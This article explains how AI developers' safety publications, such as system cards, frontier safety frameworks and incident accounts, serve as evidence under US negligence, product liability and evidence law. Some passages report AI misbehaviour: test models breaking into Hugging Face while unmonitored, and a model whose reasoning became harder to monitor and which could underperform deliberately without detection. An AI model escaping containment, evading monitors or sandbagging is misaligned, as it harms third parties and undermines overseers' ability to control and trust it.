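# AI Company Safety Publications as Evidence in Liability and Regulatory Cases

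## What do AI companies publish about safety, and which legal questions does it bear on?

A safety publication is any document in which a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) tells the public about the risks of its systems or the precautions it takes against them. The most relevant developers are those that build the largest general-purpose models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They write these documents mainly for customers, researchers and governments, but lawyers read them too. When someone sues a developer over an injury, or a regulator accuses it of misleading the public, the developer's own account of its systems' risks and safeguards may be the most detailed evidence available outside the company. The developer may also rely on that account to show that it was careful.

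Most AI cases that raise these issues are at an early stage, so courts have answered few of the questions specific to AI. They will apply legal rules that are much older than these cases.

### The documents

Company staff write nearly all of these documents, sometimes with test results from outside bodies. The most general kind is the frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will test for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, under which, the company said in 2025, a model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release and a model rated "Critical" needs them before further development. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI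 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was by then already rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023.

California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI supply one to regulators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions such as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments and for lawyers to prove that it broke them.

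A system card is the report that a company publishes with a model, describing its tests, known faults and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), health advice, false statements and alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend). It includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research. The summary at the front of the card, *Safety overview* (2026), reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that in adversarial tests the model could deliberately underperform without detection. California requires a report with each new frontier model, but a much shorter one would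 satisfy the statute.

A lawyer who relies on a system card in litigation has to establish which version was public on the relevant date, because cards change after publication. OpenAI (2026) recorded in the Astra card's change log that it had revised health scores on 22 September because of a misconfigured test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also has a change log. One card may also cover more than one product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released with two levels of safeguards, so an assurance about Fable's filters may be untrue of Mythos.

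A risk report is a broader document in which a developer assesses how much danger its models pose and argues that the level is acceptable. Anthropic issued one in August 2026, in which it judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* treats the report as essential reading alongside the system card. California requires large developers to submit summaries of some of their risk assessments to the state, but a full public report goes further.

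OpenAI's Model Spec contains the company's rules for how its models should behave, including whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a business customer and a user want different things. OpenAI first published it voluntarily in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. It is attractive to plaintiffs because they can compare its description of correct behaviour with a transcript of what the chatbot wrote.

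After an incident, a company may publish an account of what went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which described the safeguards it was strengthening. Constantin reported the details that would matter to a lawyer. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, by its chief scientist's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. The company now required monitoring of its most capable training runs, which took about 20% extra computing and was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* added that the models had been running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full hacking ability, and that nobody had instructed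 them to target Hugging Face. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but companies usually decide for themselves whether to explain an incident to the public.

Research and policy posts are the least formal kind of safety publication, and no law requires them, but they can contain strong statements. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by reward) run continues. It added that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk like those used in aviation, but called this an aspiration. OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out the company's precautions from research to release.

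Developers also report to international bodies. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers a standard questionnaire published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Participation is voluntary. The answers are quite specific. For instance, OpenAI stated that more than 100 outside testers had probed its GPT-4o model before launch.

### The law they bear on

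Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. In the United States it is mostly judge-made state law, so details vary, but the injured person (the plaintiff) generally has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case that now looks prescient. Researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a gap in the company's containment and damages millions of machines.

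Duty is rarely in doubt in a negligence case, because the law imposes a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Most of the argument would be about breach, meaning a failure to take the care that a reasonable developer would have taken. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that this standard of care is objective. A developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, and following industry practice is no excuse if the whole industry is lax. But a developer need not have adopted research that is not yet well established.

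To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. The developer may reply that the missing safeguard would not have prevented it. The plaintiff must also show that the harm was of a foreseeable kind and not too remote. Choi doubted that a developer could escape liability by arguing that its model was too unpredictable, since releasing a volatile system without proper controls is itself careless. Damage usually means bodily injury or harm to property. Courts often dismiss claims for lost profits alone, and reckless conduct that hurts nobody does not support a negligence claim.

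Product liability depends more on the product than on the seller's conduct. A seller may have to pay if the product departed from its design, if the design itself was unsafe, or if it came without an adequate warning. Lawyers often call this liability strict, meaning that care is no defence, but in practice many states judge designs and warnings by tests close to negligence. Courts have not settled whether the doctrine covers AI. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot go ahead.

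Deceptive-practice law concerns what a company told people. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the states have similar statutes that their attorneys general enforce. Under the federal act, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their choices. The government does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The company's main defense is that the statement was puffery, which is praise or assurance too vague for a reasonable person to rely on.

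In all of these civil claims, whoever brings the case initially bears the burden of proof. The usual standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim must be more likely true than not.

A US civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what happened and which law the defendant broke. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so a plaintiff who survives the motion has not yet proved anything. In discovery, the next stage, each side must hand over relevant documents and its witnesses answer questions under oath. Either side can then seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. Any remaining claims go to trial, often before a jury.

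Safety publications are especially valuable at the start of this process, because before discovery a plaintiff has no right to the company's emails or internal test results. A system card can supply the specific facts that a complaint needs and show the plaintiff's lawyers which tests to ask for later. Van der Merwe and colleagues pointed out that the vast majority of viable injury claims settle before judgment, so in many cases courts will never rule on what the documents prove.

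A company that argues "we were careful" may be making either of two legal arguments. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the company was careless, so the company wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. A due diligence defence puts the burden of proof on the company instead. This defence applies mainly to regulatory offences, and Canadian and British law offer the clearest examples. Once the prosecutor proves that something prohibited happened, such as a spill or a sale of unsafe food, the company has to prove that it took all reasonable care, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Good records are therefore useful in a negligence case but almost essential to a due diligence defence.

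### One sentence, four uses

Suppose that the system card for a chatbot contains this invented sentence:

> In testing, the model sometimes encouraged self-harm in very long conversations, so we now screen every reply with a separate classifier, which reduced these failures by 70%.

Six months later a user is badly hurt after weeks of conversation with the chatbot, and the family sues.

The family's lawyers will first cite the opening words as proof of what the company knew. They will argue that the company had seen this kind of failure in this setting before release, so it can hardly call the injury unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues made the same point about misuse, writing that courts are more likely to find a danger foreseeable when companies acknowledge it. The family must still prove breach and causation by showing that a reasonable company would have done more and that doing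 more would have prevented the injury.

The words "we now screen every reply" are a promise or representation specific enough to check. If the company had switched the classifier off for some users, the statement would be false, and an attorney general could bring a deception case even if no one had been hurt. "We take safety seriously" would probably pass as puffery. Real cards also contain checkable claims. For example, OpenAI's Astra overview says the company had added monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in the model's external deployment.

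If a rival sells a similar chatbot without screening and a user is hurt, the sentence becomes evidence of what reasonable care requires, because it shows that a working precaution existed and that another company could afford it. The first company could face the same argument if it later dropped the classifier. One company's practice does not bind the industry, and a company may well choose to do more than the law requires. The argument gets stronger as more developers adopt the precaution, because courts generally treat departure from safety-oriented industry practice as strong evidence of negligence.

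The company will want to show the jury the whole sentence to prove that it took care by testing, finding a fault, building a remedy and measuring the result. Whether it may use its own out-of-court statements this way depends on the rules of evidence. Companies seem to write with litigation in mind. Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that much of a system card has to be there "in case something goes wrong".

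The 70% figure could help either side. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar, real figure. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported cutting the responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. A defence lawyer would present that as a serious and expensive effort, but a plaintiff's lawyer would ask why the company kept the product on sale while 20 to 35% of the failures remained.

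## When can a safety publication be used as evidence?

A developer's opponents can nearly always introduce its safety publications as evidence, but the developer often cannot use them to prove that it was careful. This difference comes from the rule against hearsay and applies whether or not the publications are accurate.

In a hypothetical case, a woman suffers a serious injury in March after three weeks of conversation with a chatbot. In April the developer posts an account of the incident on its website. The account includes the sentence "our tests did not cover long conversations" and a paragraph on the 4,000 safety tests the company ran before launch. At the end, the company reports that the chatbot now refers worrying long conversations to a human reviewer.

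The woman sues for negligence and for a defective product, and she wants the jury to treat the sentence about testing as proof of carelessness. The company may also want the jury to see that sentence, because if nobody tested long conversations, perhaps nobody at the company had seen them go wrong. That would make it harder to argue that the company consciously disregarded safety, which can lead to punitive damages, an extra sum meant as punishment.

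Federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence. State courts apply their own codes, but at least 42 states have modelled theirs on the federal rules, according to a count that McQuillan (2023) cites in *Limiting Limited Liability*. California's Evidence Code differs on some points that matter here.

### The company's words against it

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts exclude it because the other side cannot question the speaker. The drafters' introductory note to the hearsay article of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2013) lists perception, memory and narration as the factors that matter in judging a witness. When the statement comes from a web page, a lawyer cannot test any of these through cross-examination.

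The injured woman avoids this problem through Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under this rule, a statement is not hearsay if a party offers it against an opponent who made it, adopted it or authorised someone else to make it. The same applies to a statement by the opponent's employee about a matter within the scope of the job, if it was made during the employment. An official incident account clearly qualifies. The reasoning is that a company cannot reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself, and it can send a witness to explain what it meant.

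The statement does not have to admit anything or have harmed the speaker when it was made, so a positive claim in a launch post can be admitted just as an apology can. The treatise chapter *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents* explains that the drafters changed the rule's title from "admissions" to "statements" in 2011 because the old word confused people. The author also does not need first-hand knowledge, so the company cannot object that a press officer wrote the account without seeing the tests.

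*In re Aircrash in Bali, Indonesia* (1989) is a good example of how far this goes. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, upheld a trial judge's decision to let the plaintiffs use an internal Pan Am report on the airline's own safety record. Pan Am had spent months on the report, which was dated one day after the crash. The court upheld the decision because all but one of the report's eight authors were experienced Pan Am crew members writing about their work. The jury had found Pan Am's management liable for willful misconduct, which removed a $75,000 limit on damages for each passenger.

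Outsiders' statements are harder to use as evidence against a developer than the developer's own. The outside bodies whose evaluations appear in the GPT-6 Astra system card, for instance, do not speak for OpenAI, so a plaintiff would have to persuade the judge that OpenAI adopted their findings by publishing them without disagreement. An anonymous post by someone who claims to work at a developer is even harder to use. Under Rule 801, the judge may consider the post when deciding whether its author was an employee, but the post alone cannot establish that.

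A statement that gets past the hearsay rule must still be relevant, and the judge can exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Even if the judge admits it, the company can contradict it. Its head of testing could tell the jury that the April account was badly worded and that the team had tried some long conversations, although she would then have to explain why the company told the public otherwise.

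### The company's words in its own defence

Rule 801(d)(2) does not cover a company's own statement when the company offers it on its own behalf. If the developer offers the April account to prove that it ran 4,000 tests, or that it had never seen a long conversation go wrong, the account is hearsay and is admissible only if another rule allows it.

If the woman's lawyer reads out a single sentence in a misleading way, Rule 106, the rule of completeness, lets the company introduce the other parts of the publication that fairness requires. For years courts disagreed about whether those parts could be admitted if they were hearsay. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Evidence Agenda Packet* (2025) reprints the 2021 report in which a federal committee proposed an amendment after four years of discussion, prompted by Judge Paul Grimm. Since December 2023, the federal rule has expressly allowed the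 completing material over a hearsay objection. So if the lawyer implies that the company tested nothing, the company should be able to introduce the paragraph about the 4,000 tests, but not ten pages on its safety culture, which aren't needed to correct that impression.

The exception for business records is less useful than it looks. It admits a record that someone with knowledge made at or near the time, as a regular practice of the business, unless the circumstances suggest it is untrustworthy. The leading case on its limits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). After an accident at a railway crossing, the train's engineer gave a statement to an assistant superintendent and a state official. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered his statement as a record made in the regular course of business, but the Court refused to admit it. Justice Douglas wrote that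 payrolls and bills of lading help to run a railroad, but the main use of accident reports "is in litigating, not in railroading". Otherwise any company could manufacture evidence for itself by regularly recording its own version of its accidents.

The appeals court had reached the same result on a different ground. In *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942), the Second Circuit stressed that the engineer had a powerful motive to misrepresent what happened. Both objections apply to the April account, which the company wrote after an injury and anticipating a lawsuit.

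*Palmer* does not rule out every accident report. A note by Dignan, *Evidence-Hearsay-Admissbility of Accident Reports Under the Federal Business*, describes a 1962 case in which the US government offered a report by a seaman's superior. The superior had compiled it because the seaman's compensation claim had to include such a report. The trial judge refused to admit it, and the government lost. The Second Circuit ordered a new trial, and two of its three judges accepted the report, for different reasons.

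A system card probably falls somewhere between a payroll record and an accident report in how well it qualifies as a business record. The company produces one regularly enough, with each major model, but writes it for the public after the tests, when it is trying to sell the model. The logs that engineers kept while running the tests are much better candidates, particularly if managers used them to decide whether to release the model. A company that hopes to prove it took care should keep those logs, since a court may not admit the card.

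Some uses avoid the hearsay rule because they do not depend on the statement being true. One is to show that users were warned, which depends on whether they could read the statement. The April account could not have warned a woman hurt in March. If the sentence had appeared in a January system card, the company could offer it to show that it had disclosed the gap, and she could offer it to show that the company knew about the gap and launched anyway. Documents the company's staff read before launch can also be admitted to explain why they thought the model was safe. In each case, the judge can tell the jury to consider the document for that purpose only.

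A separate exception covers statements about the speaker's state of mind at the time, but it does not cover statements of memory when a party uses them to prove the thing remembered. For example, "We did not know in March" is a statement of memory if it was written in April.

Live testimony is usually the best solution. The engineer who designed the tests can tell the jury under oath what they covered, which avoids the hearsay problem because she is testifying in person. But she will also face cross-examination, and the woman's lawyer will ask why none of the 4,000 tests used a conversation as long as many real ones.

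Expert witnesses have more freedom, because Rule 703 lets them rely on inadmissible material if specialists in their field would reasonably rely on it. The company's expert could therefore study the system card and give an opinion on whether the testing was sound. However, the company generally cannot have the expert read the card to the jury unless the judge finds that the card's value in helping the jury assess the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect.

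In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) expect AI standards to reach courts mainly as evidence of this sort, with system cards and adversarial testing reports among the documents that serve as rough standards. They reviewed 107 reported cases, mostly about machinery, vehicles and other older technologies, and warned that the sample was not comprehensive. In those cases, judges tended to accept experts who explained why a standard applied and then applied it, and to exclude experts who merely mentioned one. Judges were also more sceptical of documents that looked like ad hoc advocacy than of settled engineering standards, which could be a problem for a system card that a defendant wrote about its own product.

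### Repairs made after the injury

The April account also reports that a human reviewer was added as a fix. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using measures "that would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely to occur" to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to keep people from putting off safety improvements for fear that a jury will treat them as an admission of fault.

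The woman may still use the repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that. If a company witness testifies that no system could have caught these conversations, she can use the repair to challenge that testimony. A more careful witness can avoid this by not disputing feasibility. In *Michery v. Ford Motor Company*, an unpublished 2019 Ninth Circuit decision, a driver claimed that Ford should have reinforced a bumper. Ford's expert agreed that reinforcement was possible but argued that it would not have been useful. The court held that arguing about trade-offs does not put feasibility in dispute, so evidence of later improvements to other Ford vehicles remained excluded. An AI company could similarly concede that human review was possible and defend its choice on grounds of privacy, cost or delay.

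Whether the rule applies depends on the date of the injury. A 1997 committee note in the US Code (2010) explains that the rule covers only changes made after the event that caused the harm. It does not cover earlier changes, even if the product was already on sale. When a chatbot has millions of users, the same change can come after one person's injury and before another's. If a company added a reviewer in April, the rule would cover that change in the case of a woman hurt in March but not in the case of a man hurt in May, whose lawyer may tell the jury about it.

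Courts disagree about whether a later safety change must be connected to the injury to be kept out of evidence. McQuillan contrasts two medical cases. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2007), a manufacturer changed the warning label on a cooling device after a patient lost tissue in her foot. The Seventh Circuit excluded the new label, holding that the manufacturer's motive was irrelevant as long as the change made injury less likely. In *In re Davol* (2021), a federal judge in Ohio required a causal link between the injury and the change, because otherwise a measure taken ten years later would qualify. McQuillan favours the Ohio approach. The disagreement matters a good deal for AI developers, which update their models often and for many reasons, because a routine update that happens to reduce the risk is protected under *Chlopek* but may not be under *Davol*.

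Rule 407 generally protects only measures that the defendant took voluntarily. In a 2024 order, the Southern District of New York, a federal trial court, collected decisions from five appeals courts on measures taken by outsiders. In one of those cases, the National Park Service put up warning signs after a fatal bicycle accident, and the rider's family could use the signs as evidence against the business that had rented out the bicycle. Rule 407 would likewise not exclude evidence that a rival developer had started testing long conversations. In the Bali case, the Ninth Circuit also refused to protect a Federal Aviation Administration report on Pan Am, because the airline had a legal duty to cooperate with the investigation.

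The most important question here for AI developers is whether Rule 407 covers the incident account or only the repair it reports. The wording suggests only the repair, because the rule applies to measures that would have made the injury less likely. An explanation of what went wrong could not have prevented the injury, so it is hard to call it such a measure.

Most recent federal decisions treat reports on an incident differently from policies adopted after it. In *Rigsbee v. City and County of Honolulu*, a firefighter had died after a training exercise with a rescue watercraft, and the city wanted to exclude evidence of what the fire department did afterwards. In March 2019, the federal court in Hawaii ruled that the plaintiff could not use the new policies to prove fault but could use reports, investigations and self-analysis. In a second 2019 order in the same case, the court admitted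 the department's report on the death except for its recommendations. A 2021 article by defence lawyers at Goldberg Segalla lists several other cases that make the same distinction.

The authority is less solid than the Hawaii orders suggest. Both cite the Bali case to support the view that initial investigations are not remedial measures. But the Ninth Circuit expressly left that question open, reporting only in a footnote that two courts took that view and one did not. Massachusetts courts have gone the other way, extending the rule to the results of a defendant's investigation into the causes of an accident, according to the state's Guide to Evidence (2026).

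A judge who followed *Rigsbee* would therefore let the jury see "our tests did not cover long conversations" and black out the paragraph about the human reviewer. A Massachusetts judge might well exclude both. The wording could also matter, because a judge would struggle to separate the finding from the repair in a sentence such as "We now test long conversations, which our earlier tests did not cover."

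A document can itself be a remedial measure. The treatise chapter *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined* gives the example of a memorandum from a Union Pacific manager, several months after an accident, that told staff to enforce a policy of keeping railway cars away from a crossing. By that logic, a new rule in OpenAI's Model Spec or a new warning in an app would also count as a remedial measure.

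### The difference in California

Many AI developers have their headquarters in California, and plaintiffs often sue them in state court there. Section 1151 of the state's Evidence Code resembles Rule 407 but mentions only negligence and culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court of California held that Section 1151 does not apply to strict product liability.

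Ault was a passenger in a Scout, an off-road vehicle, when it fell 500 feet into a canyon in 1964. He blamed its aluminium alloy gear box. The jury heard that the manufacturer had switched to malleable iron three years after the accident, and awarded him $700,000. The court upheld the verdict, reasoning that a strict liability plaintiff need not prove negligence or culpable conduct. It also thought it "manifestly unrealistic" that a mass producer would leave a fault in place, and risk many more lawsuits and a damaged reputation, just to keep evidence from one plaintiff. That reasoning seems at least as strong for a company that can update every user's chatbot overnight.

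Justice Clark dissented, writing that car makers change hundreds of things each year for reasons such as cost, and that a jury that hears about one change may take it for an admission. AI developers could raise the same objection, since their products change even more often.

A decade later the court applied the *Ault* rule to warnings. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing Co.* (1984), an ironworker slipped on an oily roofing panel and fell. The court held that the jury could consider a warning the manufacturer added to its dealer literature after the accident. If the April account had announced a new warning about long conversations, the woman could use it in the same way.

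The plaintiff can use evidence of the human reviewer only if she has a live strict liability claim. Section 1151 still excludes that evidence from her negligence claim, so the judge would have to tell jurors to consider it only for strict liability. Whether a chatbot is a product is still an open question, and if the judge decides it is not, she loses both the strict liability claim and the evidence.

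She also needs to stay in state court, because federal courts apply Rule 407 even when California law governs the rest of the case, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Michery*. Since 1997, Rule 407 has expressly covered product defects. A federal jury in San Francisco would not learn about the reviewer, though a state jury there hearing the same product claim would, so a defendant entitled to move the case to federal court has a good reason to do so.

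Section 1151 is unlikely to exclude the sentence about testing in either claim. In *Fox v. Kramer* (2000), a lower court had ruled that a hospital's review of a patient's treatment was a remedial measure. The Supreme Court of California affirmed the judgment because a different statute makes such reviews confidential, but it declined to endorse the lower court's reasoning. Goldberg Segalla counts *Fox* among the decisions that admit investigations as evidence.

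A few other states also depart from the federal rule. Hawaii's Rule 407 allows later measures as proof of a dangerous defect in product cases. Texas follows the federal exclusion but admits a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser as proof of the defect. An email to subscribers would fit that description better than a public blog post.

### Proving what was on the page

Whoever offers the April account must first show that it is genuine. The federal test, which Hurwitz and Lu quote, is easy to meet and requires only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims. A paralegal can testify that she opened the company's website on a given day and saved the page, or the woman's lawyer can formally ask the company to admit that it published the text. Companies rarely contest authenticity, and a copy that the company hands over from its own files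 is even harder to dispute.

Later edits cause more trouble, because many blog posts have no change log and a page saved in November proves little about what users could read in March. Lawyers often use the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of websites, but courts generally want a sworn statement from someone who knows how the archive works before they accept a copy. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence, so it should keep every version of the account. Quietly deleting the sentence about testing would probably hurt the company more than leaving it in.

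The text of an incident account can matter as early as a motion to dismiss, before anyone has to prove anything. At that stage the judge normally looks only at the complaint, but can consider other material in two ways. Judicial notice lets a judge accept a fact that nobody could reasonably dispute, such as the date the company posted the account. Incorporation by reference treats a document as part of the complaint if the complaint quotes it at length or depends on it. Complaints against AI developers already quote incident accounts, so developers have reason to attach the full text and argue that it undermines the quotation.

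These doctrines have limits. In *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018), the Ninth Circuit criticised defendants who use them to introduce their own version of the facts at this stage. The judge in the invented case could accept that the April account mentions 4,000 tests, but if the complaint plausibly alleges otherwise, she could not accept that the company ran them or that they were any good.

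### Drafts, messages and lawyers

In discovery the woman can ask for anything relevant to the case that is not privileged, as long as the burden of producing it is proportionate. The material does not have to be admissible at trial. She will want the drafts of the April account, the margin comments and the messages staff exchanged before launch. Suppose an early draft read "we decided not to test long conversations because of the launch date". That draft would be evidence that the company chose to leave the gap in testing that the published account describes.

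In federal court, an engineer's message about the tests is usually admissible against the company under the part of Rule 801 that covers employees' statements. California's Evidence Code is stricter and generally requires the company to have authorised the employee to speak for it on the subject, so a senior safety executive's message may qualify where a junior engineer's does not. The engineer's message may still be admitted to show that the company knew of the problem, because that use does not depend on the message being true.

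Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that employees' answers to a company lawyer's questionnaire were privileged, but that the other side could still ask them what had happened. So the engineer does not have to reveal what she told the company's lawyer about the tests, but she must say whether anyone tested long conversations. Copying a lawyer into an engineering discussion does not make it privileged. Few courts recognise a separate privilege for self-critical analysis.

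A related rule protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare in anticipation of litigation, although the other side can sometimes obtain the factual parts by showing substantial need. If the company says it investigated the March injury because it expected a lawsuit, it may keep the file private, but it has more or less conceded that the report is the kind of document that *Palmer* excludes. If it says it investigates every incident routinely, it has a better argument for using the report, but it will find it harder to justify withholding the drafts.

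Publishing the April account gives up any confidentiality in its text, but usually not in every conversation with the lawyers who reviewed it. That changes if the company relies on the lawyers' work at trial. For example, if a witness tells the jury that a thorough legal investigation found no sign of earlier trouble, the woman can demand to see the investigation, because a party may not use privileged findings as proof and withhold the rest.

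## Do published safety practices set the standard of care?

Published safety practices usually do not set the standard of care. Judges and juries decide for themselves how much care was enough. A jury may treat a developer's published practices as evidence of what reasonable care required, but a developer that falls short of them is not automatically negligent, and one that follows them can still lose.

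A company's frontier safety framework is not itself the legal standard of care, which makes the plaintiff's job harder. Her lawyer can compare the framework with the company's test records to show that the company skipped a test, but must also persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have run it.

### The Hand formula

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, two men working from a tug carelessly adjusted the mooring lines of the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, at a Manhattan pier. The barge broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the man in charge of the barge had left 21 hours before it broke loose. The court had to decide whether the barge's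 owner was also at fault.

Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. Tugs were constantly moving barges around the wartime harbour, so careless work was foreseeable, and the court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

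Lawyers and experts argue about the quantities in Hand's formula, though Hand put no figures into it and jurors rarely do any arithmetic. An example with numbers shows how a published commitment bears on those quantities.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to spend two weeks testing very long conversations before each release, then skips the test to launch on time. The test would have cost $2 million, mostly in delayed sales. Skipping it leaves a 5% chance that a fault only long conversations reveal will cause $100 million in injuries. The expected harm is 5% of $100 million, or $5 million, which is more than the test would have cost, so skipping it looks careless.

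However, no test finds every fault, and this one is worth its $2 million cost only if it would prevent at least that much expected harm. If it would catch 60% of such faults, it would prevent $3 million of expected harm, and the company should still have run it. If it would catch only 30%, it would prevent $1.5 million, and a reasonable company could have decided to spend the money on something better.

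The promise is not part of this calculation. The company made the same promise in both versions of the example, but it was careless in only one. The framework still helps the plaintiff as evidence about the figures. A company that planned to run the test before every release evidently thought the test was affordable and the risk worth checking. Its lawyers would have to explain what changed. They may have a good answer, for example that engineers had found a cheaper way to detect the same faults.

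In a real case, the two sides would disagree about every number. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new model contains an unknown fault. The developer may also argue that delay hurts people who would have benefited from the model, such as patients, or programmers defending their systems against hackers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan considers it a major advantage of negligence over strict liability that a court can weigh benefits to outsiders when it decides whether the developer behaved reasonably.

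### Industry custom

A developer that skipped a test may argue that its competitors do not run the test either. Hand (1932) dealt with that kind of defence in *The T. J. Hooper*, 15 years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, and within a day they met a gale off the New Jersey coast. Each tug lost a barge. The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no radio receivers, which would have given the crews a weather warning in time to take shelter.

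Tug owners did not generally supply radios, although some crews had them. The appeals court still upheld the finding against the tugs. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts have the final say. He still gave custom some weight, and in *Carroll Towing* he suggested that it might settle whether a barge needed someone aboard at night.

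Industry custom can help either side but seldom settles a case, as Hurwitz and Lu found in their survey of older technologies. In *Jablonski v. Ford Motor Co.* (2011), for instance, the Supreme Court of Illinois said a jury may consider compliance with regulations and industry standards, but did not treat compliance as a bar to liability. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance Co.* (2022), a federal court in Georgia let jurors consider international engineering standards as one factor, but would not tell them that violating a standard was automatically a breach.

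The date of a standard also affects what it can prove. Hurwitz and Lu describe a 2002 Mississippi case, *Fillingane v. Siemens*, in which the court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court allowed a plaintiff to use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. By the same reasoning, someone hurt by a chatbot in 2025 could not prove what developers knew that year with a rival company's 2026 framework alone. She might be able to use it to show that a particular test was possible in 2025, if an expert could confirm that the necessary methods existed then.

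Hurwitz and Lu doubt that AI standards deserve as much weight as older ones. Custom is persuasive largely because it reflects accumulated experience, and AI companies and standards bodies are writing their rules before they have much experience to draw on. A court might reasonably give more weight to a brake standard that engineers have revised after decades of crashes than to a new AI standard.

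Choi sees a case for giving customary practice in AI more weight because developers disagree so much about what good practice is. Courts generally judge doctors and lawyers by customary care, so a practitioner who follows a recognised school of thought is not negligent, even if most colleagues prefer another. If courts treated AI developers the same way, published frameworks would matter much more, since they would help show which schools of thought exist. But this standard mostly applies to licensed professions that regulate themselves, and computer science is not one of them.

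### Is there a custom among AI developers?

The study by Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI is useful here, although they designed it to assess companies' risk management rather than to identify a legal custom. They divided their 65 weighted criteria among four parts of risk management: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored 12 companies on every criterion and gave quotations from the company's framework and their reasons for each of the 780 scores.

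They also calculated that a company adopting the best practice any of the twelve had published on each criterion would score 54%, three times the actual median.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Best published practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

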